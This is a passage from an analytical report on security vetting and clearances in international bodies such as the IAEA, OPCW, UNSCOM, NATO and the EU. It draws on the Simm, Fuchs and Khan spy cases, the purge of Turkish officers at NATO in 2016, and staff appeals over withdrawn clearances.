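Confidential IAEA papers have ended up with a government under inspection at least once. Middle Eastern intelligence officials said in a 2022 Wall Street Journal story, republished by Human Rights Voices as *Iran used secret U.N. records to evade nuclear probes*, that such papers had circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" of Iran collecting and analysing its highly confidential documents. These included questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Iran called the accusation "slanderous", Francois Murphy reported for Reuters. Director General Rafael Grossi said the incident dated back several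 years, in Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), so the 2022 story and the IAEA's accusation may concern the same papers.

The published accounts do not establish how Iran got the documents, so they do not show that a lack of vetting was to blame. A staff member or another government's diplomat may have passed them on, or Iran may have broken into a computer. Iran itself had complained in 2021 that more than a thousand people from all the member states, including some who had left their diplomatic missions, had accounts on the website where the agency posts reports for its board. Reports on that site could leak without any help from the staff. Planned inspection questions are more worrying, because the agency would be unlikely to post those for its members to read.

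Iran has also made the opposite accusation. Iranian sources quoted in Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* alleged that Iran's confidential communications with the IAEA had gone to Israel, but nobody has established that they did.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and weapons stores under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its confidentiality rules are in an annex to the treaty, which has sections on staff conduct and breaches, according to the contents list in Acts Online's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Japan cited the annex as a model when governments were negotiating the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

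Under the annex, each post has a written description of how much confidential information the holder needs. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW itself grants what it calls a "clearance". Before an employee sees confidential information about activities in Brazil, for example, the OPCW must give Brazil at least 30 days' notice. The annex gives the employee's own government no part in the decision to grant clearance.

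This covers more people than the IAEA's right of refusal, because it includes staff who never leave the office in The Hague. For those staff, though, the annex gives the state concerned only notice, with no express veto. Inspectors also need a state's acceptance before they can visit, and notice of their proposed designation serves for both clearance and acceptance.

The OPCW is also better prepared for a leak. Its Director-General can waive an employee's immunity after a serious breach, which allows a national court to hear the case. A standing commission hears confidentiality disputes between the organization and a member state, though such a body can only deal with leaks that someone has noticed. South Korea proposed an independent commission for the IAEA in 1996, and Iran asked for one modeled on the OPCW's in 2021.

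### UNSCOM and the staff that governments lent

The clearest case of inspectors serving both an international body and their own governments involved the United States and its allies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so it borrowed them from governments, many of which kept paying their salaries. It also relied on these governments for intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane.

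Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors. From 1996, UNSCOM teams eavesdropped on the Iraqi security units they suspected of moving this material. This was a problem because some of these units also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the same radio network could carry conversations about where to move documents and where he would sleep. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who had led many of the searches, spoke openly about the eavesdropping after resigning in August 1998.

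In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. American officials confirmed that they had helped UNSCOM with intelligence but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. In March the Washington Post reported that American agencies had hidden their own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling its leaders. Richard Butler, the Australian who headed UNSCOM, denied having let any government use it for spying. UNSCOM clearly worked closely with intelligence services, but how much its leaders knew, and how far the United States used the results against Saddam personally, remain in dispute. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and it never let UNSCOM back after the American and British bombing of December 1998.

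National vetting would not have prevented any of this. An American intelligence officer on loan to UNSCOM could have held, and deserved, the highest clearance the United States grants. The problem was the officer's loyalty to Washington, which the clearance would have confirmed.

The UN responded by changing whom inspectors worked for. The United Nations (1999) issued rules that required staff lent free of charge by governments to follow the instructions of UN officials. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission and asked that its inspectors be treated as international civil servants and drawn from as many countries as possible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, ran the commission. He accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving nothing in return. The UN paid the new inspectors and they answered to Blix, but he had no better means than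 the IAEA of finding out whether any of them also reported to someone in their home country.

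## When the state that clears staff makes a mistake or is infiltrated

Unlike Blix, NATO can ask each member's national security authority to check its staff, but those checks are reliable only if the authority is. Herman Simm, a Russian agent, headed Estonia's authority from June 2004 to November 2006.

### Herman Simm's two careers

Simm spent 25 years in the militia, the police force of Soviet Estonia, and left as a colonel. According to the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*, the fullest official account of the case, the KGB (the Soviet security service) first contacted him in 1968, and he became a regular informant in 1985, largely on his own initiative. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, a Der Spiegel article (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010), describes him organising the defence of the parliament building against Communist hardliners in May 1990. By December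 1994 he ran independent Estonia's national police. He lost that job in May 1995 amid allegations of corruption, which he denied.

That summer Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer from Tallinn, recruited Simm for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Simm says it happened in Tunisia in July, after Zentsov threatened to expose Simm's own KGB past. The Security Police don't believe he was blackmailed. They describe an aggrieved man who wanted money and a general's rank and agreed at once. NATO's investigators thought he might have been a Russian sleeper agent all along.

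On 3 August 1995 the Estonian defence ministry hired him to run an analysis office. A year later he took over its service for handling state secrets, and in 2001 he took over the department for protecting them. On 1 June 2004, two months after Estonia joined NATO, he became head of the ministry's security department, which also made him head of the national security authority. He became an adviser in November 2006 and retired in March 2008.

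Simm photographed documents and later copied them onto memory cards, which he carried in a pill container with a false bottom. His second handler, Sergei Yakovlev, lived under a false Portuguese identity and met him all over Europe. They avoided Britain because it had too many cameras and Norway because it was too expensive. The SVR paid Simm about €1,000 a month.

Nobody has explained publicly what gave Simm away. The Warsaw Institute reports that one of his Russian handlers led Western services to him. The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and investigated with help from the FBI and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. On 16 September Yakovlev phoned Simm to cancel a meeting, and the police recorded the call. They arrested Simm outside a shopping centre on 19 September, and he confessed. On 25 February 2009 a court sentenced him under a plea agreement to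 twelve and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay 20 million kroons, about €1.3 million, in damages. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he won parole in December 2019.

### What he passed

The Security Police counted at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and 362 containing classified information from foreign states and international organizations. Most of the 362 were marked Confidential, and none in the count was above Secret, although Simm had top secret access. He also collected at least 2,908 internal Estonian papers on defence. Press totals are less precise: the Associated Press gives over 2,000 pages, and *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* in Maclean's gives nearly 3,000, which is close to the number of internal papers and may come from it.

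NATO flew its own investigators to Tallinn. They worked under American supervision, according to *Defense Ministry pressured as US investigates Simm* (Withers, 2008). Schmid and Ulrich quote the investigators' classified 141-page report as ranking Simm the spy "most damaging in Alliance history". He had given the SVR intelligence reports, secret military plans, and details of how NATO bought, installed and maintained its encryption equipment.

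Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, was calmer. According to Lobjakas (2009), in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*, he said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe" and that no system would need rebuilding from scratch. Aeg had Estonia's reputation to protect, so NATO's own judgement on the encryption systems deserves more weight. But the loss may still have been limited. Lobjakas notes that the members with the largest intelligence services filter what they give to NATO as a whole, so Simm could betray only what they had been willing to show 26 governments.

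### Why the clearing office is a worse place for a spy

Estonia's national security authority handled the exchange of secret documents with both NATO and the EU, so Simm could access most of what the country received. An ordinary official can leak only the documents he or she handles in his or her own job.

The office also held personal information about candidates for clearances. Part of Simm's job was to answer up to sixty questions about each candidate, including any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. A foreign service normally has to find out for itself who has access to secrets and who among them might be recruited. The Security Police found that Simm had collected personal data that could help a foreign service pick out other Estonians and draw them into treason.

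Simm's authority also issued the certificates that let Estonian officials see NATO and EU information. A spy in his position could approve another spy, or delay somebody honest and inconvenient. Nobody has shown publicly that Simm did either, and he could not have done it entirely alone, because the Security Police carried out their own background checks. But after his arrest, NATO had reason to doubt every certificate issued during his two and a half years in charge, because a Russian agent had run the office that issued them. NATO could not recheck those people itself and needed Estonia to do it.

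Warnings went to him too. Suppose that in 2005 a security officer in Brussels had begun to suspect an Estonian translator at headquarters. NATO's rules would have sent the report to the Estonian national security authority, and Simm could have warned the SVR the same week. Something close to this did happen. At a counterespionage conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum in 2006, participants received a CD of known and suspected spies, with details of double agents, and Simm passed it on for a bonus of €5,000. Schmid and Ulrich's wording leaves it unclear whether the list covered Russians spying on NATO or for it. Officials told Lobjakas that the case had cost the allies no agents, which fits the first reading better. Either way, Moscow learned whom its opponents were watching. (A central vetting service would be just as attractive a target, with every member's nationals in one set of files.)

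### How the checks missed him

The Security Police, who checked Simm when the ministry hired him, defend their work. The law gave them ten days for the check, and they found nothing against him. Because a refusal would have cost him his job, it needed reasons that would stand up in court. They also say that Simm "was not recruited at the time of security check".

That is hard to accept, because by their own dates he was collecting documents for the SVR from the summer of 1995, before his top secret access began on 29 November. If Simm's story about Tunisia is true, he was already an agent when the ministry hired him. Whatever the truth about his recruitment, he passed further checks over the next twelve years while he was certainly spying.

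A longer investigation might have given more weight to Simm's dismissal from the police eleven weeks before he joined the ministry. It would have been less likely to uncover his KGB connection, because the KGB left no lists of its officers and informants in Estonia, although it did in Latvia and Lithuania. The failure of the later checks is harder to excuse. Simm had half a dozen properties, took frequent holidays and collected expensive paintings, and under NATO's standards investigators are supposed to look for unexplained money at the top clearance level.

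Foreign officials also failed to detect Simm. NATO's experts examined and approved Estonia's system for protecting secrets before the country joined. Simm had been running the defence ministry's part of that system since 1996, so the experts were partly inspecting his work. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly paid him as a source on Russian activities in the Baltic states.

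### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

Estonia's vetting failed because a Russian agent fooled it. Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs with its doubts on file.

Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about him, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had recruited him, vouched for him, and Fuchs got his clearance. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, write that a significant number of scientists with Communist beliefs got clearances during the war because winning it was the priority. That may well have been a reasonable decision for Britain, which was short of physicists, but the United States had no part in making it.

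From 1943 Fuchs worked in America on the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, admitted him because the British mission had assured Groves that British security had cleared all its members. The FBI recorded in an internal summary that the project never asked it to investigate Fuchs or any of his British colleagues, and it could not step in uninvited because it had agreed in April 1943 to leave the project's staff to military intelligence. In 1944 an MI5 officer advised against mentioning Fuchs's politics to the Americans. Groves was told that Fuchs had been cleared but not that there were doubts about him, much as NATO today receives only the conclusion on a one-page form.

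It happened again after the war. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, to clear Fuchs for a visit. The Commission cleared him by letter sixteen days later, and the FBI found no sign that anyone had asked it for even a name check. Earlier that year MI5 had kept Fuchs under surveillance for several months because the security officer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, distrusted him. Fuchs had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers, and MI5 found nothing.

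American codebreakers finally exposed Fuchs. In 1949 the FBI matched a decoded Soviet message to a paper he had written, and passed his name to MI5. It could also tell the British that a captured German document listed him as a Communist. Fuchs confessed after interviews with MI5 and received a fourteen-year sentence on 1 March 1950 (*What's the Context?*, British government history blog, 2020).

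The FBI then wanted to question Fuchs about his American contacts, but British officials made it wait until 20 May, citing the trial, the period for an appeal and awkward questions in Parliament. When agents saw him, he picked out photographs of his courier, Harry Gold. Britain's mistake in clearing Fuchs had damaged the United States, but because Britain held him, it also controlled when the Americans could find out the extent of the damage.

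Even after the arrest, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager said it was still policy to accept British and Canadian clearances, "just as they accept ours". In March 1950 the FBI suggested to the US Attorney General that the clearing government send a report on each person, instead of only confirming the clearance, and that the person fill in a questionnaire the Bureau could see.

Britain preferred to improve its own vetting. Kassimeris and Price describe its move to active background investigations, known as positive vetting, as an effort to convince the Americans that Britain took security seriously. In November 1950, after another Harwell physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, had disappeared to the Soviet Union, a member of parliament proposed a joint board with the United States and Canada to harmonise the screening of atomic scientists. Prime Minister Clement Attlee replied that none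 was needed because the two sides already worked closely together, according to Hansard (1950), the parliamentary record. But talks on renewing atomic cooperation had already collapsed, which Hewlett and Duncan cover under the heading "Fuchs and failure" in *Atomic Shield*, the official American history.

### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Under its founding treaty, all three governments had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see the secret designs, according to *Part 1* (2021), an online history of the Abdul Qadeer Khan case. Officials in London and Bonn should therefore have been asked to approve Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

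Khan got in through FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner. He started in May 1972 and was inside the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Dutch authorities checked him only lightly. He wrote on a questionnaire that he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Security at the plant was no stricter. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that the centrifuge building had a snack shop and that people without full clearance regularly passed through.

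Frits Veerman warned the Dutch security service that his colleague Khan was spying for Pakistan. The service already knew about Khan's activities, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) by the SP, a Dutch political party with a case to make against the ministers of the day. Expatica reports that Ruud Lubbers, then a minister and later prime minister, has said the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go. Khan left for Pakistan with centrifuge blueprints around the start of 1976, and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

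Britain seems to have learned about the Khan affair late. In January 1980 a member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had kept quiet for four years. According to Hansard (1980), Thatcher did not dispute the delay and answered that a Dutch report, which Britain had received in confidence, examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing. The partners' joint committee did not discuss the affair until June 1979.

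In the published version of its report, the Dutch government said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had taken or passed on secrets, according to the archive site Kernenergie in Nederland. The secret version, from 1979, concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Parliament did not learn this until a radio programme broadcast it in January 2005. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned.

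The three governments' public response was a Dutch inquiry into the Netherlands' own conduct. The governments do not seem to have needed a new rule, since the treaty already required joint consent, but nobody had applied that requirement to a subcontractor's employee.

### How many spies does vetting catch?

Three famous failures say little about how often vetting works. The best public figures come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, examined 209 Americans who had spied or committed related offences since 1947. Most had convictions. A few had defected, died or escaped trial in some other way. Adding up Herbig's figures for the clearance each person held when the spying began gives these totals:

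| Began spying | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 68 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 67 |
| All | 138 | 62 | 9 | 209 |

About two-thirds of the spies had a clearance when they began spying. Of the 62 who did not, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and at least a dozen had lost their own access and sold what they remembered or had kept. The share without clearances has grown partly because the definition of spying has widened to include offences such as illegal exports of military technology.

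Most of the 138 probably passed their vetting honestly and began spying later. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) calls this the more common path, although it cites an earlier PERSEREC study and so isn't independent evidence. Their ages also suggest this. Just over half of those who began after 1990 were forty or older, and vetting early in a career cannot detect a grievance that develops decades later. According to the History News Network, PERSEREC's 2002 study therefore favoured more attention to people who already had clearances over an intensive focus on new applicants.

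But the 138 did not necessarily all turn late. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an American academic, and then told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department's staff in 1985, got a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one, and spied with his wife for three decades. Herbig's list of offenders without clearances includes his wife but not him, so he is probably among the 138. Ana Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, before she became the US Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on the country. Her instructors there had her practice taking polygraph tests.

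Rechecks catch some people. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed to pass a routine polygraph sixteen months later. The CIA and FBI looked into his travel and finances, and he was in custody by November 1996. But rechecks also depend on what people choose to report. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had to declare his foreign contacts, but he declared his Chinese lover under a man's name.

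None of this shows what share of would-be spies vetting stops, because the database leaves out people whom vetting rejected or deterred. Whether vetting stops ninety out of a hundred would-be spies or none, all those who get through will have clearances when they are caught, so the database would differ only in size. It also leaves out spies whose cases remain classified and spies nobody has found, as Herbig acknowledges. It covers only Americans, and Estonia's ten-day check in 1995 was very different from an American Top Secret investigation.

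### Did the system catch Simm?

Estonia's Security Police present the Simm case as a success, with some justification. They were separate from the office Simm ran, so he could not use his position to stop the investigation. They shared evidence with NATO partners, secured a conviction within six months of the arrest, and told the public more than most services would have.

But the investigation began thirteen years after he started spying and eighteen months after he had left the clearing office. Vetting did not produce the lead, which came from the Russian side if the Warsaw Institute is right. Vetting did not expose Fuchs either. MI5 had vetted and watched him before American codebreakers found him. A colleague noticed what Khan was doing, but it made no difference. Counterintelligence caught two of the three, with help from other countries, after their clearances had given them years of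 access.

It also mattered that Estonia wanted to catch Simm. He had sold the Estonian army's deployment and battle plans, and the Security Police believed a quick conviction would help repair Estonia's reputation with its allies. The Dutch government had more to lose by being open, and its partners waited years for an explanation. A government that had deliberately put a spy in charge of its clearing office would have had no reason to open a case.

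## When a government withdraws clearances from its own nationals

While Estonia cleared a man it should have refused, in 2016 Turkey withdrew its approval from hundreds of its officers at NATO, including many whom the alliance's top commander trusted and wanted to keep.

### The purge of Turkish officers

On 15 July 2016, members of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and failed. The government blamed Fethullah Gulen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, who denied organising the plot. By December the authorities had arrested nearly 38,000 people and removed more than 100,000 from government jobs, according to Military Times.

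About 900 Turkish officers were serving with NATO around the world. *Turkey's purged officers stuck in limbo* (Schultz, 2017) describes two of them, who both said they had nothing to do with the coup. When they heard about it, one was giving a barbecue at home on NATO's military base in Mons, Belgium, and the other was shopping for a Mercedes.

Turkey issued the recall orders over several months. *Turkey Purges NATO Military Envoys after Failed Coup* (Emmott, 2016) reported that Ankara sent a classified dispatch on 27 September ordering 149 military envoys to return home within three days from NATO posts in Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain. According to a Turkish military official at NATO and two farewell letters, the authorities dismissed and imprisoned most of them on arrival. The official said that Turkey had fired about 400 military envoys in all. Only nine of the 50 military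 staff in its delegation at NATO headquarters remained, and Turkish military representatives had missed recent meetings.

More names followed every week, usually late on a Friday. Schultz (2016) reports in *Purged Turkish officers want NATO support* that officers learned by word of mouth who was on the latest list. Even an officer who was on none of the lists was arrested when he went to Ankara for a supposed meeting. More than six weeks later, the authorities still had not let him contact his wife and children in Brussels.

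Officers who refused to go home lost their passports, pensions and access to their bank accounts. Police stopped relatives in Turkey from leaving the country, and some relatives went to prison. The government also took away the officers' diplomatic status and their Top Secret clearances.

On 7 December General Curtis Scaparrotti, the American in charge of NATO's military command in Europe, said publicly that about 150 of the roughly 300 Turkish officers in the command had gone and about 75 replacements had arrived. He did not suspect any of those who had left of involvement in the coup. "I had talented, capable people here," he said. He called the effect on the command "noticeable" rather than serious, but most of those who had left were senior, and he expected Turkey to take a long time to replace its trainers and top pilots. A Turkish newspaper responded with a huge headline accusing him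 of supporting Gulen's followers.

Published totals for the purge differ because they cover different groups. Scaparrotti counted officers at command posts in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, while the October figure of 400 also included people in the United States. By July 2017, according to Schultz, the government had labelled more than two-thirds of the 900 as suspects, which would be over 600 people.

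NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, confirmed that some of the purged Turkish officers had applied for asylum but didn't say how many. Germany and Norway had granted it by the following summer, while applicants in Belgium and the United States were still waiting. At Mons, NATO let the purged families stay in their houses for a while and keep their children in the base school. Their replacements, who were loyal to Erdogan, moved into nearby houses and looked away when the families passed.

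### Why NATO could not keep them

Turkey could have removed these officers without using the clearance system, since they belonged to its armed forces and an ordinary transfer order would have ended their postings. Losing their clearances mattered more afterwards, because it made it harder for them to return to NATO in another job.

Some of the officers asked NATO to let them apply for posts that did not require a Top Secret clearance, but NATO's staff regulations appear to rule this out. According to the NATO Administrative Tribunal (2014), the alliance's court for staff disputes, the regulations let NATO appoint people only if it has received a clearance certificate from the government of their own country. A purged colonel applying for a junior office job would still have needed a certificate from Ankara. A second nationality might not have helped, because the condition refers to the "country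 or countries" of which the person is a national. Under that wording, somebody who became German and remained Turkish could need certificates from both governments.

Turkey also chose the replacements and vouched for them. NATO's one-page confirmation could not have shown whether Turkey had picked a newcomer for skill or for devotion to its president. One purged officer wrote to colleagues that selection now depended on "complete loyalty to an increasingly erratic and dangerous regime". He was not a neutral witness, but Schultz also found that the replacements had far less experience. Scaparrotti could use the need-to-know rule to limit what the replacements saw, but he could not ask for the old staff back.

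It is unclear whether this was a political purge or a security measure. A government that has just survived a coup attempt has good reason to suspend clearances before investigating, and the plotters had briefly taken the Turkish military chief, General Hulusi Akar, hostage. Some of the purged officers may have been guilty. Scaparrotti thought well of his officers because he had worked with them, but such judgments can be wrong, and NATO's experts had once thought well of Herman Simm's arrangements in Estonia too.

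Even so, it is hard to believe that individual investigations produced new suspects every Friday and eventually covered two-thirds of the Turkish officers at NATO. The government kept secret the charges against those it had jailed. Colonel Aziz Erdogan, one of the dismissed officers and no relation of the president, wrote that the victims shared a Western education and a secular outlook. If he was right, the government was probably removing officers for their background and views as well as looking for plotters.

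NATO had no way to find out, because it did not have the Turkish files and, as Military Times noted, had no procedure for monitoring the condition of a member's army. Stoltenberg said that prosecuting the plotters was Turkey's right and pointed to Erdogan's promise to respect the rule of law. Scaparrotti raised the officers' welfare with Akar, who promised to look into it personally. An officer in hiding told Schultz that Akar's promise meant nothing because he could not even protect himself.

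The purge also made the officers greater security risks. By the end of 2016, many had no income, had family members trapped in Turkey, and still knew what they had learned in their NATO jobs. Even a vetting officer who was sure the original accusation was false would have had good reason to hesitate before clearing them again.

### The Belgian technician

Civilian staff have contracts with NATO, so their government cannot simply order them home. It can still get them dismissed by withdrawing their clearance. Under Article 3 of the staff regulations, withdrawal leads to immediate termination or dismissal. Article 9 gives the head of a NATO body the right to end a contract if the person's country withdraws the clearance or does not renew it. Van Achter, in a lawyers' note on the rules, reads them as obliging NATO to act in both cases, but in the Tribunal's summary of the text, dismissal is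 automatic only after a withdrawal.

NATO's Appeals Board, which heard staff disputes until the Tribunal replaced it in 2013, declined to review national clearance decisions as early as 1970 (Decision No. 18). The Tribunal dealt with the consequences of a clearance withdrawal in a judgment of 9 January 2014. The appellant was a Belgian computer technician who had worked since 2005 for the agency that ran NATO's communications, first in Brussels and then in The Hague. He had a Top Secret clearance and unrestricted access to the agency's networks.

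In December 2011 he sent an email from his NATO account to his private Gmail address. He had labelled it unclassified, but it contained Restricted and Secret information. Investigators concluded that he had disguised the contents on purpose and had also taken classified material home on storage devices at least ten times. The agency gave him a formal warning in March 2012, put him on low-level duties under close supervision, and reported the matter to the Belgian authorities.

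The agency was therefore willing to keep him, at least for the time being. Belgium had renewed his clearance for five years that February but withdrew it in June. The agency suspended him on full pay and ended his contract on 31 July. By then he had appealed to the Belgian body that reviews clearance decisions. In February 2013 it ruled that no classified information had become public and that the withdrawal was disproportionate, and ordered the authorities to clear him again for two years.

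He then tried to get his job back. He emailed the agency's payroll and benefits manager in March, was told that the legal department was looking into it, and appealed in April. He argued that the only reason for his dismissal no longer existed, and that the agency should have kept him suspended until the Belgian appeal was over. He claimed up to €1.5 million for the 25 years of employment he might have had.

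The Tribunal held the appeal inadmissible because the dismissed employee had not challenged his dismissal within the 60-day limit. The restored clearance was a new event, but it did not reopen the time limit, because judges could only assess the dismissal as of the date it took effect, when Belgium had already withdrawn the clearance. The regulations did not entitle him to remain suspended while he appealed the withdrawal in Belgium, or to a new decision if he won. His email to the payroll manager did not count as a formal request to return to his job.

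The 60 days would have run out at the end of September 2012, almost five months before the Belgian body decided. Someone in the same position would have to appeal at NATO before knowing the result at home. Even an appeal made on time would probably have failed, since the Tribunal described the termination as "regular". The Tribunal said the technician could have sought an agreement to suspend the time limits, but an employer can refuse. Van Achter concludes that the only remedy left seems to be a proper application for reintegration, with an appeal to the Tribunal if NATO refuses.

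### MF v eu-LISA

EU rules leave more room for a hearing, but this helped one Romanian employee of eu-LISA, the agency that manages large EU computer systems for security and justice, very little. The *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2022) calls him MF. He started in February 2018 on a five-year contract. The vacancy notice had required a clearance at EU Secret level and warned that the agency could end the contract of anyone who failed to get one.

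MF began work while Romania was still investigating him. In November 2018 the Romanian authority gave a negative opinion. He appealed to the same authority, which turned him down in April 2019. He then went to the Court of Appeal in Bucharest. Meanwhile the agency looked for another post for him and concluded that all its posts required a clearance. In July its executive director told him that the agency could not wait for the Romanian court. The two met on 12 September, and on 29 October the director ended the contract with three months' notice.

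The Romanian objection concerned offences from the late 1990s. Under Romanian law, these had been removed from MF's criminal record in 2004, and he wanted someone to tell the authority in Bucharest. The Commission's security rules provide for a hearing after an unfavourable assessment, which seemed to be a way to get this done.

MF had trouble finding out which office should hear him. On the day of the meeting he wrote to the Commission's Security Authority, which had arranged the Romanian investigation, and copied in the agency. The Commission answered that it was not his security authority because his contract was with eu-LISA. The agency had not yet adopted its own rules on classified information, although EU law required it to. It later argued that its executive director had been the security authority, and that MF could have asked him for the hearing when the two met in September.

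The court sided with the agency, finding that MF had never asked eu-LISA itself for this kind of hearing. It did not count a copy of an email to the Commission as a request to the agency, and in later comments he had complained about not being heard without asking for a hearing. This seems harsh, since his employer had not settled in its own rules who was responsible.

The court's second reason affects other staff more. Even if MF had asked properly, the lack of a hearing could undo the dismissal only if a hearing might have changed the result. The agency had no duty to seek clarification from Romania, and Romania had already rejected the argument about the clean record. On this reasoning, an employer can mishandle the hearing in almost any way and still win, because only the national authority can change the result.

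MF accepted that Romania's assessment bound the agency, so the court did not have to decide whether an EU body should be bound by a national refusal it has reason to doubt.

The EU Civil Service Tribunal, which used to hear such cases first, had already given employers wide discretion in *Arguelles Arias v Council* on 21 November 2013. *The Offici@l* (2026), a newsletter from the Brussels law firm DALDEWOLF, explains that an institution may end a contract when the national investigation finds a risk to the person's loyalty or integrity. Judges step in only for irregularities such as an obvious error of assessment. The employee has to supply evidence strong enough to make the institution's view implausible, which is hard for someone who may not have seen the full investigation file.

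Under the same judgment, an institution may refuse an employee access, depending on its internal rules, even if a national appeals body has found in the employee's favour. DALDEWOLF rates the prospects of overturning a dismissal as limited.

### Appeals in the clearing state

A staff member can challenge the finding itself only under the law of the clearing state. A 1998 law gave Belgium a specialised appeals body, which reviews the Belgian authority's decisions wherever the person works. The technician in The Hague could therefore use it, but a Turkish officer living near NATO's base in Mons could not, because no Belgian authority had made the decision.

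An appeal is free but must be filed within 30 days of notification. The appeals body obtains the administrative file from the national security authority, including the investigation report and the reasons for the decision. Applicants may read the file at the registry five working days before the hearing, although the body can withhold parts of it to protect sources, other people's privacy, a continuing investigation or the work of the intelligence services. Applicants must attend in person and may bring a lawyer.

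The body has sixty days from receiving the case to decide, though the technician's appeal took seven months. It can uphold the decision, send the case back for more investigation, or order the authority to grant the clearance. It must give reasons. An applicant who loses can go to the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, but only on points of law.

Staff of the EU institutions who have also lost their jobs need to challenge the dismissal in a separate case, alongside the one about their clearance. They have three months to complain to their employer and, if the complaint is rejected, another three to go to the EU courts. Belgium's Constitutional Court made the clearance case a little easier in February 2025, when it indicated that a person can go to the national appeals body without having challenged the dismissal.

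Other countries may offer much less protection. In May 2005 Bulgaria withdrew the clearance of Aleksandar Sabev, a major in military intelligence, with an order that cited a legal provision and gave no other grounds, according to the text of the case on the legal database Lexploria. He moved to the army's general staff, lost his clearance there too, and lost his job in March 2007. The European Court of Human Rights eventually ruled that no court with "full jurisdiction" had examined the dismissal, as ECHRCaseLaw's *Violation of right to a fair hearing* reports. The ruling puts some pressure on European governments to let judges review the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. But the court did not notify Bulgaria of Sabev's complaint until January 2017, almost ten years after the dismissal.

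Turkey is also subject to that court, and the purges gave it many dismissals to examine. Mehmet Kandemir, who had worked on information security at TÜBİTAK, the state research council, was one of those dismissed. The court found that Turkish judges had not effectively reviewed his dismissal, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal*. Kandemir did not work for NATO, but a purged officer who wanted to clear their name would have had to return to a country that was jailing their colleagues and start in the same national courts.

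### How far should an organization defer?

NATO's judges could not have decided whether Belgium was right about the technician without the Belgian file, which they had no right to see. If they had ordered his return anyway, they would have risked exposing every member's secrets. A government that feared having to defend its evidence before foreign judges might also stop reporting its suspicions, or send less material to the alliance. Wrongly excluding someone also does less harm than wrongly trusting them, because an organization can compensate the person but cannot get a leaked document back.

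The argument that secrets belong to states, which may therefore decide who sees them, is less convincing. It justifies letting Turkey control access to Turkish papers, but a NATO office also holds papers from Germany, Britain and the United States, and a Turkish withdrawal shuts the person out of those as well. Germany gave asylum to purged officers, presumably because German officials believed they faced persecution in Turkey. Yet NATO's staff regulations would have let Turkey keep those officers out of a job that involved reading German documents, even if Germany had no objection.

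Belgium's independent appeals body can examine a vetting file and overturn a decision without revealing the sources, but it does so under Belgian law, with powers over a Belgian authority. This kind of review works best in countries where the government obeys its courts, and those countries are the least likely to purge their own officials. Nobody outside the Turkish state could review and overturn the decisions against the officers at Mons, so a clearance withdrawn for political reasons had the same effect at NATO as one withdrawn for spying.

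Even without an appeals panel that can see national files, NATO could treat access and employment as separate questions. It would still have to cut off a person's access on the day the clearance was withdrawn, but it could suspend the person on pay until the national appeal ended, as the technician asked. In his case this need not have cost more. NATO owed him 90 days' pay in place of notice and, by his account, another five months' pay for the loss of his job, or about eight months' pay in total. The Belgian appeals body ruled less than seven months after his dismissal. Paid suspension would have done little for the Turkish officers, who could not safely appeal at home.

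## When a member government is distrusted or leaves

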